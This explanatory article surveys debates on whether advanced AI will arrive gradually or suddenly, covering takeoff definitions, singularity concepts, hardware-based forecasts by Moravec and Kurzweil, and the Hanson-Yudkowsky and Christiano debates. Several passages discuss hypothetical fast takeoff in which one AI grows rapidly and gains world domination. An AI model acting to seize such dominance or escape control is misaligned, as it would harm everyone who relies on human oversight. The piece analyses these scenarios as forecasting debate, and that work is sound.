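# Will advanced AI arrive gradually or suddenly? Singularity forecasts and their critics

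## What do gradual progress, sudden progress and the singularity mean?

Computer scientists, economists and forecasters have argued for decades about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive. Some expect a sudden change, brought about by one system far better than anything before it or by AI that improves itself until its abilities grow explosively. Others expect many smaller steps, slow enough for people to notice and adjust. The pace matters almost as much as the outcome, because governments and companies could do a great deal about a change that took twenty years and very little about one that took a week. But people on both sides use the same words in different senses, so defining those words resolves part of the disagreement.

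Forecasts usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all of that work. Many forecasts of either one start from compute, the amount of calculation used to train, run or experiment with an AI system, because outsiders can at least estimate it from chips and spending.

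*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats AGI as a family of related concepts rather than a single threshold. These include AI that can perform most economically valuable work, AI that matches top professionals at virtually every cognitive task, and AI that can automate AI research. Forecasts vary widely with the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the study cites, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047. The median date for "full automation of labour", which sounds similar but also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116.

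### When, how fast, and with or without jumps

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and forecasters have many levels to choose from. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that people now typically mean the time until some form of superintelligence. He also lists the time until AI visibly affects the physical world, until AI has taken over AI research, and until a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between a capability existing in a laboratory, its deployment in widely used products, and the transformation of society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

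Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, or to a transformed world. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. According to the essay *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would give governments and other institutions time to react, and would let people test each more powerful system before the next.

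Forecasters measure takeoff from different starting points. In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured it from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could automate all of them. Davidson's takeoff ends about where Bostrom's begins, so two forecasters who both predict a five-year takeoff are describing different periods if one uses Davidson's definition and the other uses Bostrom's.

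Timelines and takeoff are separate questions. One person might expect AGI in sixty years and superintelligence within a week of it, while another might expect AGI in 2028 and then thirty years of gradual improvement. A third question is whether progress will include jumps, meaning points where AI suddenly lands far above its previous trend.

Many writers obscure this last distinction by saying "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time than a sudden one. If AI improves smoothly, people can use the AI they have at each stage to help build the next. If the decisive advance comes suddenly, nobody will have applied AI seriously to AI development until near the end. This argument assumes that middling AI is useful in research, which is disputed, but calling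 a smooth takeoff "slow" is misleading either way.

### How large is a jump?

The most common measure of sudden progress comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. The page defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from extrapolating past progress. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. In computer chess, for example, the page finds a discontinuity in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress at previous rates.

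Suppose the best score on some test has been doubling every six months, and a new system scores eight times the previous best. That is three doublings at once, or 18 months of progress at the earlier rate.

There is one refinement. Some progress was due anyway, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which applies the measure to the history of technology, subtracts it. In its own example a quantity has been growing by two units a year. The last record, five years old, stood at 600 units, and a new development takes it to 800. Those 200 units equal 100 years of progress, of which five were expected, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the previous best in the doubling example was six months old, the same subtraction leaves a jump of 12 months rather than 18. For a steadily doubling score the general rule is

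size of jump = (doubling time × log₂ of the improvement) − time since the last record,

where log₂ is simply the number of doublings.

The investigation calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and one of 100 years or more "large". It adds "robust" when the old trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it. These thresholds suit ships and bridges better than AI. On a trend that doubles every six months, a ten-year jump means twenty doublings at once, or a roughly million-fold improvement, so an AI system could astonish everyone in the field and still fall far short of "moderate".

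The chess example shows that the measure needs careful use. *Historic trends in chess AI*, a later study by AI Impacts, dated the jump to 2008 and put it at four years, in otherwise very regular progress. Part of the jump came from a change in testing rather than from the programs. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, whose ratings supply the data, had moved some programs to much faster computers at about the time that a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead.

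How sudden a jump looks also depends on the curve fitted to earlier progress. The SS *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that this was a jump of around 400 years if ship sizes are expected to grow linearly or exponentially. Royal Navy ships, however, had been growing faster than exponentially, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only about 11 to 13 years early.

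The same machine can also produce a jump on one measure of progress and none on another. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, a gain equal to more than a century of previous progress in crossing speed. Yet AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' progress in planes' airspeed records until 1956. According to Grace, planes had been getting steadily faster for years but could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed for the crossing. Once they could, the transatlantic speed record rose in a single day to reflect those years of improvement.

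A jump in progress is different from a change of pace. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record for the highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Around the same time, the record began rising by about 5.7 degrees a year, up from about 0.4. Grace suspects that the change of pace is often the more basic event, and that the jump only marks the start of the faster period.

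### Continuous progress can be very fast

By this definition, progress can be extremely steep without any jumps. If a score doubles every month and every new system lands exactly on the trend, the score rises 4,096-fold in a year with a discontinuity of zero, and progress that fast would transform the world. On a trend that rises 2% a year, a new system that is 22% better than the last counts as a ten-year jump, although an improvement of that size would not transform the world.

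Strictly speaking, AI that improves AI counts as continuous progress. AI Impacts describes a feedback loop in which each step makes the next one easier and so a little quicker, with no single step standing out from the one before. But if the growth rate climbed high enough and soon enough, the result would be "much like a discontinuity from our perspective". Mowshowitz makes a similar point about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. He writes that it will have no exact starting moment, but that it is still useful to speak of a time by which it has clearly begun.

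Steady progress can seem sudden to people who can't measure it well. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of an abrupt takeoff, that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once somebody knows what to plot, without looking gradual at the time. It gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while observers can measure it only vaguely. For the first few years they would see practically nothing. Its IQ then reaches 24 in the fifth year, 73 in the sixth and 219 in the seventh, so the AI goes from well below almost every adult to well above all of them in two years, even though its growth rate never changed. IQ is a poor scale for machines and the numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows how two people could watch the same events and disagree about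 whether progress had been sudden.

### Christiano's economic test

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition of slow takeoff that anyone can check against figures for world output. According to his post "Takeoff Speeds", quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over "a complete 4 year interval" before it first doubles within a single year. He added that the same should hold at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on.

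The word "complete" is essential because when output doubles in one year, it has also at least doubled over the four years ending with that year, provided it did not shrink over the other three. If the four-year doubling did not have to finish first, almost every takeoff would count as slow.

"Slow" is also relative. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19% a year. A takeoff that Christiano would call slow could take less than a decade, which Bostrom would call moderate.

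The four-to-one ratio can also be used to compare the future with the past. AI Impacts searched historical estimates of world output for any doubling that did not follow an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. It found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years, and a similar jump probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates for those times are sparse and rough. If they are roughly right, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would have no precedent in the last five thousand years, a period that includes the Industrial Revolution.

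The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out a weakness in the test, which is that AI can advance gradually and still show up suddenly in world output. In a hypothetical economy, AI produces 0.1 units and everything else produces 100. If the AI part grows fivefold every year while the rest stays constant, total output after each of the next five years is 100.5, 102.5, 112.5, 162.5 and 412.5. It rises by about 62% over the first four years and more than doubles in the fifth. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, although the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. A takeoff counts as slow only if weaker AI is used widely enough, for long enough, to double world output before much stronger AI arrives. The test therefore depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on how smoothly the technology improves, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the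 other.

### Three senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or stops having a defined value. Exponential growth never reaches one, since something that doubles every year is still finite on any date, but a curve whose doublings take less and less time can reach infinity on a definite date. Real things do not follow such a curve all the way, so when a trend points to infinity, it is safest to infer that the trend will break. The size of the Royal Navy's ships was on such a curve in the nineteenth century and would have become infinite in the late 1860s if the trend had continued. Instead, Grace notes, it apparently took forty years for anybody to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

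"Singularity" has had at least three meanings when applied to history. The oldest is accelerating change, with no reference to intelligent machines. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before.

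The next sense is an intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good described in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", published in *Advances in Computers*. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits him with originating the concept of the singularity, though he did not use that name. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good's argument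 does not establish how fast machines would improve. That depends mathematically on how much better each machine is than the last and how long the work takes, and he specified neither. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but this did not happen.

The third sense is a limit on prediction, described by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge quoted von Neumann and Good, but thought von Neumann had only normal progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, whether through computers, networks, people closely joined to computers, or biology. He called that arrival "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared it to the rise of humankind, which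 no other animal could have foreseen, and said other science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future.

One of these ideas can be true without the others. Technology could keep accelerating for a century without any machine designing its successor. AI could also pass human ability in many small steps, with no explosion, and still leave people unable to guess what it would do next. In current arguments about AI, "singularity" usually combines the last two senses and means a predicted point at which AI improves so fast that past trends no longer help anyone forecast the future.

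Vinge's limit on prediction applied to what lay beyond the singularity, but he still forecast when it would come. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open in late 2026. He also acknowledged that hardware progress might instead level off in the early 2000s and that nothing might ever "wake up". Like the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

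## How did computer speed become a date for the singularity?

To forecast human-level AI from hardware, a forecaster estimates how many calculations the human brain performs per second, works out how fast the price of computing is falling, and calculates the year in which an affordable computer will match the brain. Moravec, who built robots that could see at Carnegie Mellon University, began making such estimates in the 1970s, and Kurzweil later made the method famous.

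### From the retina to the brain

Nobody can count the brain's calculations directly, so Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

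1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (one MIPS is a million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave Moravec 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain. This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much work per cubic centimetre as the retina does.

Moravec checked his figure for the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that figure, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

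The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the target, 100 million MIPS. Moravec set them aside because he thought nobody would tie up a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person could do. He instead forecast when a computer costing about $1,000 would reach the target. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. From this trend, he concluded that home computers would get there before 2030.

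The calculation behind such a date is short:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(speed of the brain ÷ speed affordable today).

According to Moravec, a typical AI or robotics program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS to work with. The figure for the human brain is 200,000 times that, or 17.6 doublings away. If speed doubles every 18 months, reaching it takes about 26 years, which gives a date of 2024.

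### Kurzweil's steeper curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted connections between neurons instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Yet he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023, slightly earlier than Moravec's date. He assumed that the simple calculations in a neural network would cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary ones, which almost cancelled the difference. He also expected the doublings to keep speeding up. In his data on 49 machines, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

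Kurzweil offered a small mathematical model to explain this. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and because engineers use existing computers to design new ones, W grows at a rate proportional to V. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. He then added spending on computing, which rises exponentially too. If spending grows as e^(bt), then

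dW/dt = c · e^(bt) · W, which gives W proportional to exp((c/b) · e^(bt)).

This is one exponential on top of another, so the growth rate keeps rising. (Kurzweil's printed solution has t² in the exponent, which gives a slower curve than his equations imply, but he fitted the faster curve to the data.) The model puts no limit on spending or on what engineers can learn, and it leaves out software.

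Kurzweil's best-known dates came later. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly claimed that an AI will be able to do everything a human can do by 2029, and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on his record, reports that the 2045 date depends on his expectation that $1,000 will then buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. The computers made in one year would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined. Kurzweil does not explain why the threshold is a billion. If computing power doubles every year, choosing a million or a trillion instead would move the date ten years earlier or later.

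### A robust date for the wrong thing?

Large errors in the brain estimate have little effect on the predicted date. A tenfold error amounts to 3.3 doublings, or about five years if computing power doubles every 18 months. A thousandfold error amounts to ten doublings, or about fifteen years. Kurzweil likewise wrote that errors of several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) would shift his dates by relatively few years.

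In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls estimating the brain's computing power at 10¹² operations per second in the early 1970s, 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. Between the last two estimates, he also cut the price of the computer he had in mind from $10,000 to $1,000. Together, these two changes meant that matching the brain required a hundred times more computing per dollar, which should have added ten years at a steady 18-month doubling. But the price of computing had started to fall faster, so his forecast moved only from "about 2020 or 2030" to "about 2030".

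His dates moved much further when he changed his mind about who would pay. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme could wire together enough chips in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected a project on that scale, and he predicted a suitable supercomputer in about twenty years if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did on their own supercomputers.

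The date also depends on the pace of doubling. The 17.6 doublings in the 1998 example end in about 2016 if each takes a year, 2024 if each takes 18 months, and 2033 if each takes two years.

However, all of these dates are for when a powerful enough computer will exist. They are also dates for human-level AI only if human-level ability comes with the hardware, and even a careful estimate of the brain's computing power can't test whether it does. Forecasters who expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to lead to military robots made the same assumption.

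Moravec had a historical argument for it. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but tight budgets kept AI programs at about 1 MIPS, and the field made little progress. After 1990 their computing power doubled every year, and machines soon began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had thought existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. The progress of the 1990s fits Moravec's view better, but researchers were also learning to use programs that adjusted themselves to data, so faster machines do not explain all of it.

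Kurzweil was more cautious about the assumption than his critics sometimes acknowledged. He called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He thought the most compelling plan for the software was to copy the brain's design, eventually using scanning robots the size of blood cells, which he expected by 2030.

### Where would the software come from?

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves (2011) thought the forecast failed at this point. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that running today's software faster would not produce human-level intelligence. That would take much better software, which required a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They expected this understanding to come slowly because of a "complexity brake": as scientists learn more about a natural system, their knowledge has to become more specialised and their theories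 grow more complicated. Breakthroughs in brain science also arrive irregularly, whereas Kurzweil's schedule depended on them accelerating.

In *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, AI Impacts summarizes Allen and Greaves's argument, which considers three possible routes to the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045. AI Impacts objects that they gave no measure of how fast the relevant fields were moving or how far they had to go. Without such a measure, saying that progress is slow and the goal is far away cannot rule out a particular year.

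Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, which he had written partly to answer the charge that software was "stuck in the mud". *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes the rest of his reply at length. Allen and Greaves had pointed out that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law and could stop holding. Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics, where nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. The comparison shows that a total can be predictable when its parts are not, but not that this is true of technology. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules, whereas nobody has derived Kurzweil's curve from the behaviour of engineers.

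His argument about complexity was stronger. He estimated that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain, which has around 100 trillion connections. Most of the brain's structure must therefore consist of repeated patterns, and experience supplies the rest. An AI can learn from experience too. The genome's size limits how long the design can be, though a short design may still be very hard to find.

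Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected the premise that people must understand a mind before they can build one. He was thinking of brain scanning, but the point turned out to apply more widely. Developers built the language models of the 2020s without a deep theory of human thought, by training large neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting many numerical connections) on enormous amounts of text. Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that capable software had to wait for brain science, but the software also didn't come from copying the brain, as Kurzweil had favoured.

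Kurzweil and Moravec had nevertheless described something close to what happened. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that computers would read and model text by the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. Moravec wrote in 1998 that big computers "at the factory" would process large training sets and cheaper machines would then run copies of the result.

### From running a brain to training one

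If training produces the software, the computing power needed for training is a better guide to the date than the computing power needed to run the finished system. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built her 2020 "biological anchors" model on that idea. She used it to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future".

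The human brain is evidence that some amount of compute is enough to produce general intelligence, but it is not obvious which amount to use. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists six candidates. The "lifetime anchor" is all the computing a brain does from birth to age 32. The "evolution anchor" is all the computing done over the course of evolution since the first neurons. Three neural-network anchors start from a network with roughly the brain's processing power. They estimate the compute needed to train it using scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a network's size and its training needs. The three differ in how long the AI must act before it learns whether it did well, which in the hardest case is years. The sixth anchor starts from the genome. Cotra gave most weight to the neural-network anchors and reserved 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

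The lifetime anchor shows how much the change matters. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, as Moravec estimated, performs 10²³ while growing up. Human designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and the French AI safety centre CeSIA reports that Cotra's median for this anchor was much higher, about 10²⁸. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5%. Moravec's $1,000 computer, running at the brain's speed, would take about three million years to perform 10²⁸ operations. A cheap computer that could run a humanlike mind is therefore of little use until somebody has trained that mind on a vastly larger computer.

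In 2020, Cotra combined these computing estimates with forecasts of hardware prices, better algorithms and developers' spending, and arrived at a central date of around 2050. The anchors differ by many factors of ten, and each factor of ten adds about five years at an 18-month doubling time, so the choice of anchor can move the date by decades. Some readers treated the evolution anchor as an upper limit, but *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that evolution also needed an environment for animals to live in, and that simulating one would take far more computing than storing text or running an Atari game.

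### Modis on milestones and S-curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis complained instead that Kurzweil was careless with trends. Part of his complaint concerned a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* that shows major events in the history of the universe, life and technology coming ever closer together. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) reported that the data came from two of his own articles and were much weaker than they looked. One of his fourteen lists of milestones had come without dates, so he filled them in himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil then counted an average of thirteen of the lists as a fifteenth independent source. This badly weakens the chart as evidence that all of history is accelerating, but it does not affect the data on computer prices, which Kurzweil and Moravec took from actual machines.

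Modis's broader objection was that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. Growth follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and a sets the steepness. Early on, this is almost identical to an exponential. When growth has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is too high by p/(1 − p). At 10% of the ceiling the gap is only 11%, which is easy to miss in noisy data, but halfway up the exponential is twice the true value.

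In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) tried to estimate how far away the ceiling was. Kurzweil often wrote that technology was reaching the "knee" of its curve, where growth becomes explosive. Modis argued from oil production, world population and Moore's law that a knee appears at roughly 7% to 13% of the ceiling, so that at most a fourteenfold increase remains. But an exponential has no knee, as Modis himself explained, and where people see one depends on the scale of the graph, so three examples, one of them unfinished, can't reliably show how much growth remains.

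Kurzweil had accepted in 2001 that each technology follows an S-curve. In his view, a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes and integrated circuits from single transistors. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, answered that growth slows between successive S-curves. This is the more useful disagreement, because a slow period of ten or twenty years would make a dated forecast wrong even if growth later resumed.

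Modis made forecasts too, and some failed badly. In 2012 he predicted that the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, and grow further only later. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's population was online. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) claims more success with his milestones. The exponential trend implied five new ones by then, but he counted none and expects the next in about 2033. However, his count depends on what he accepts as a milestone, and it would be different if he included smartphones or modern AI.

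### How the dates turned out

Kurzweil was too optimistic about the price of computing. He predicted that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, but according to *Halfway to the Singularity*, his own data put the real figure about a hundred times lower. Closing that gap would take ten years if computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months, and the essay forecasts slower progress. It estimates that $1,000 could buy at most 10¹⁹ calculations per second by 2045, ten million times less than the singularity date requires.

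Dividing Kurzweil's figure by a hundred gives about 10¹⁴, which Moravec said the brain needed and expected $1,000 to buy before 2030. Moravec's hardware forecast therefore looks roughly right. But the most recent machine in Kurzweil's data is a specialised Google AI chip rather than a home computer, and its simple operations are not equivalent to Moravec's general-purpose instructions.

Faster computers did not make robots capable as soon as Moravec predicted. In *Rise of the Robots*, written in 1999, he thought 1,000 MIPS would be enough to guide working robots reliably through unfamiliar places, and that such machines were less than a decade away. By 2008 a $1,099 laptop ran at about 10,000 MIPS. *Scientific American*'s updated version of the article raised the requirement to 10,000 MIPS and still predicted robots that could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage by 2010. By the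 time of that update, Moravec's own company had sold its first dozen robots, which followed routes that a person had shown them. General household robots did not arrive in 2010. Computers had passed the speed he first thought sufficient, but robots were not as reliable as he had expected. His estimate of the speed needed had also risen as computers got faster.

Moravec said that if his assumption was wrong, people would one day find skills that robots could not master even with as much computing power as a brain. Housework now looks like a possible example, although slow progress there could also reflect a lack of training rather than some missing principle. It is too early to judge his forecast of a freely moving robot with human intellect by 2040, or Kurzweil's forecast for 2029.

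Scores for Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions depend heavily on who does the scoring. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he rated 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as entirely or essentially correct. Volunteers from the online forum LessWrong, whose results appear in *Halfway to the Singularity*, split his claims for 2009 into 172 statements and judged 42% true and 46% false. For 2019, they judged 24% of 105 claims true and 67% false. Many of the failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction but too early.

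Both men were right that growing compute would drive AI forward. Neural networks were decades old when they began to beat other methods at recognising images and speech in the 2010s, and a major reason was that researchers could now train large ones on graphics chips. In the 2020s developers improved language models largely by training bigger networks on more data with more compute, although better algorithms helped too. Moravec was wrong to think that nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to imitate one person. Once trained, a model can serve millions of people at once, and AI companies have spent billions on the computers to train and run them.

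## Why do some expect jumps and others steps?

Even if forecasters knew when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI, they would not know whether its abilities would arrive suddenly or gradually. Two long debates produced most of the arguments on that question. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson held the first in 2008 on their shared blog, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. In the second, in 2021, Christiano argued against Yudkowsky that progress would be gradual, in blog posts and online chats.

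### Hanson and Yudkowsky

"Foom" is a nickname for a sudden explosion in an AI's abilities. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's definition of it as a fast, local increase in capability. "Fast" means weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "local" means that one AI pulls far ahead of everything else in the world. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson described the idea more dismissively, as a "small project machine in a basement" that might take over the world after growing for a weekend.

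Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made his team radically productive, even at improving the tools. He concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

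Hanson thinks intelligence is like this too. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he sees it as a large collection of tools, none fully general, with most of the value in the more specific ones. If so, no single discovery could improve all of them at once.

Yudkowsky found the comparison between self-improving AI and Engelbart's mouse "flabbergasting". Engelbart's team had improved its tools but not the brains using them, whereas an AI that could redesign itself would also be improving the inventor. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he predicted that self-improvement would either stall or accelerate rapidly, because a gentle takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had used compound interest as his illustration, where the growth rate can take any value and no threshold separates slow growth from fast.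 Without an estimate of the rate, the argument can't rule out growth at a pace people could follow.

Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. If improvements to the process of invention matter most, growth should have sped up most after advances such as culture, writing and science. But the arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, and Hanson thought it implausible that writing had caused farming. Yudkowsky replied that growth rates were the wrong measure. A wolf that hunts better but needs more food is a better design, yet the land may support fewer wolves. The wolf example is sound, but the reply left his theory with no historical measurements to check it against.

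They also disagreed about how far AI could surpass human ability. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models treated artificial minds as cheaper versions of human ones, when they might be much faster and better designed. He pointed out that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human. He also listed many visible flaws in human thinking and expected an AI to do much better than people just by correcting those flaws. Hanson answered that he could spot a flaw in something, such as a car's bumper being too heavy, without having any idea how to build it.

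The size of the predicted leap troubled him too. He estimated that an AI growing from insignificance to world domination would have to increase its capacity about 10²⁰-fold, which in a week would mean doubling every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky said this was not his forecast. He imagined some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before it could build machines out of individual molecules, with more growth after that.

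### Christiano's worse versions and Yudkowsky's missing ingredient

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be computer copies of human brains, which now looks unlikely. Christiano made the gradualist case without that assumption. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his argument that anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful version a little earlier. So AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it.

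Competition strengthens this argument. If a trivial change would make a product ten times better, a company selling it has a strong incentive to find that change, so large opportunities should not last long. Hanson had listed conditions that keep competitors close, including leaks of information, common standards and dependence on one another's supplies. A leader is more likely to pull away when quality depends on a few crucial choices. He thought the farming and industrial transitions had produced less lopsided victories than earlier ones mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

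The value of a company's lead depends on how fast the technology is improving. If ability doubles every six months, a company with a six-month lead is twice as capable as its nearest rival. If ability doubles every week, the same lead makes it about 67 million times as capable. Competition is therefore good evidence that no company will get far ahead while progress is moderate, but it can't show that progress will stay moderate.

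Yudkowsky thought that many inventions depended on a missing ingredient, or "secret sauce". The Wright brothers did not succeed by building a plane with four times the wingspan of the last one that failed, and the Hiroshima bomb was not a larger version of an earlier bomb. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its trade. He expected that the first AI to transform the world would likewise come from somebody discovering how to make machines truly intelligent, rather than from a bigger version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

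The atomic bomb is a better example for Yudkowsky than the airplane. The Wright brothers' first plane flew only a few hundred feet at a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. Grace calculates that even if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. It was a poor version of a valuable technology, as Christiano would expect. An atomic bomb, by contrast, does not explode without the critical mass of material needed for a chain reaction.

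In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts considers whether AI might be useless until it is nearly complete, as half a word processor is, and then suddenly become valuable. It objects that an invention with large economic effects should also produce a jump in broader measures that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that such jumps are rare. It also does not think a simple key idea would make a jump likely, since people have discovered many simple things without causing one.

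### What if somebody finds a faster method late?

Researchers might overlook a much better method for years while their computers keep getting faster. Whoever finds it can immediately run it on hardware that took decades to develop. Yudkowsky called this unused potential an "overhang". In 2008 he believed that computers were already far ahead of AI theory, so getting AI right could cause a "huge, discontinuous jolt".

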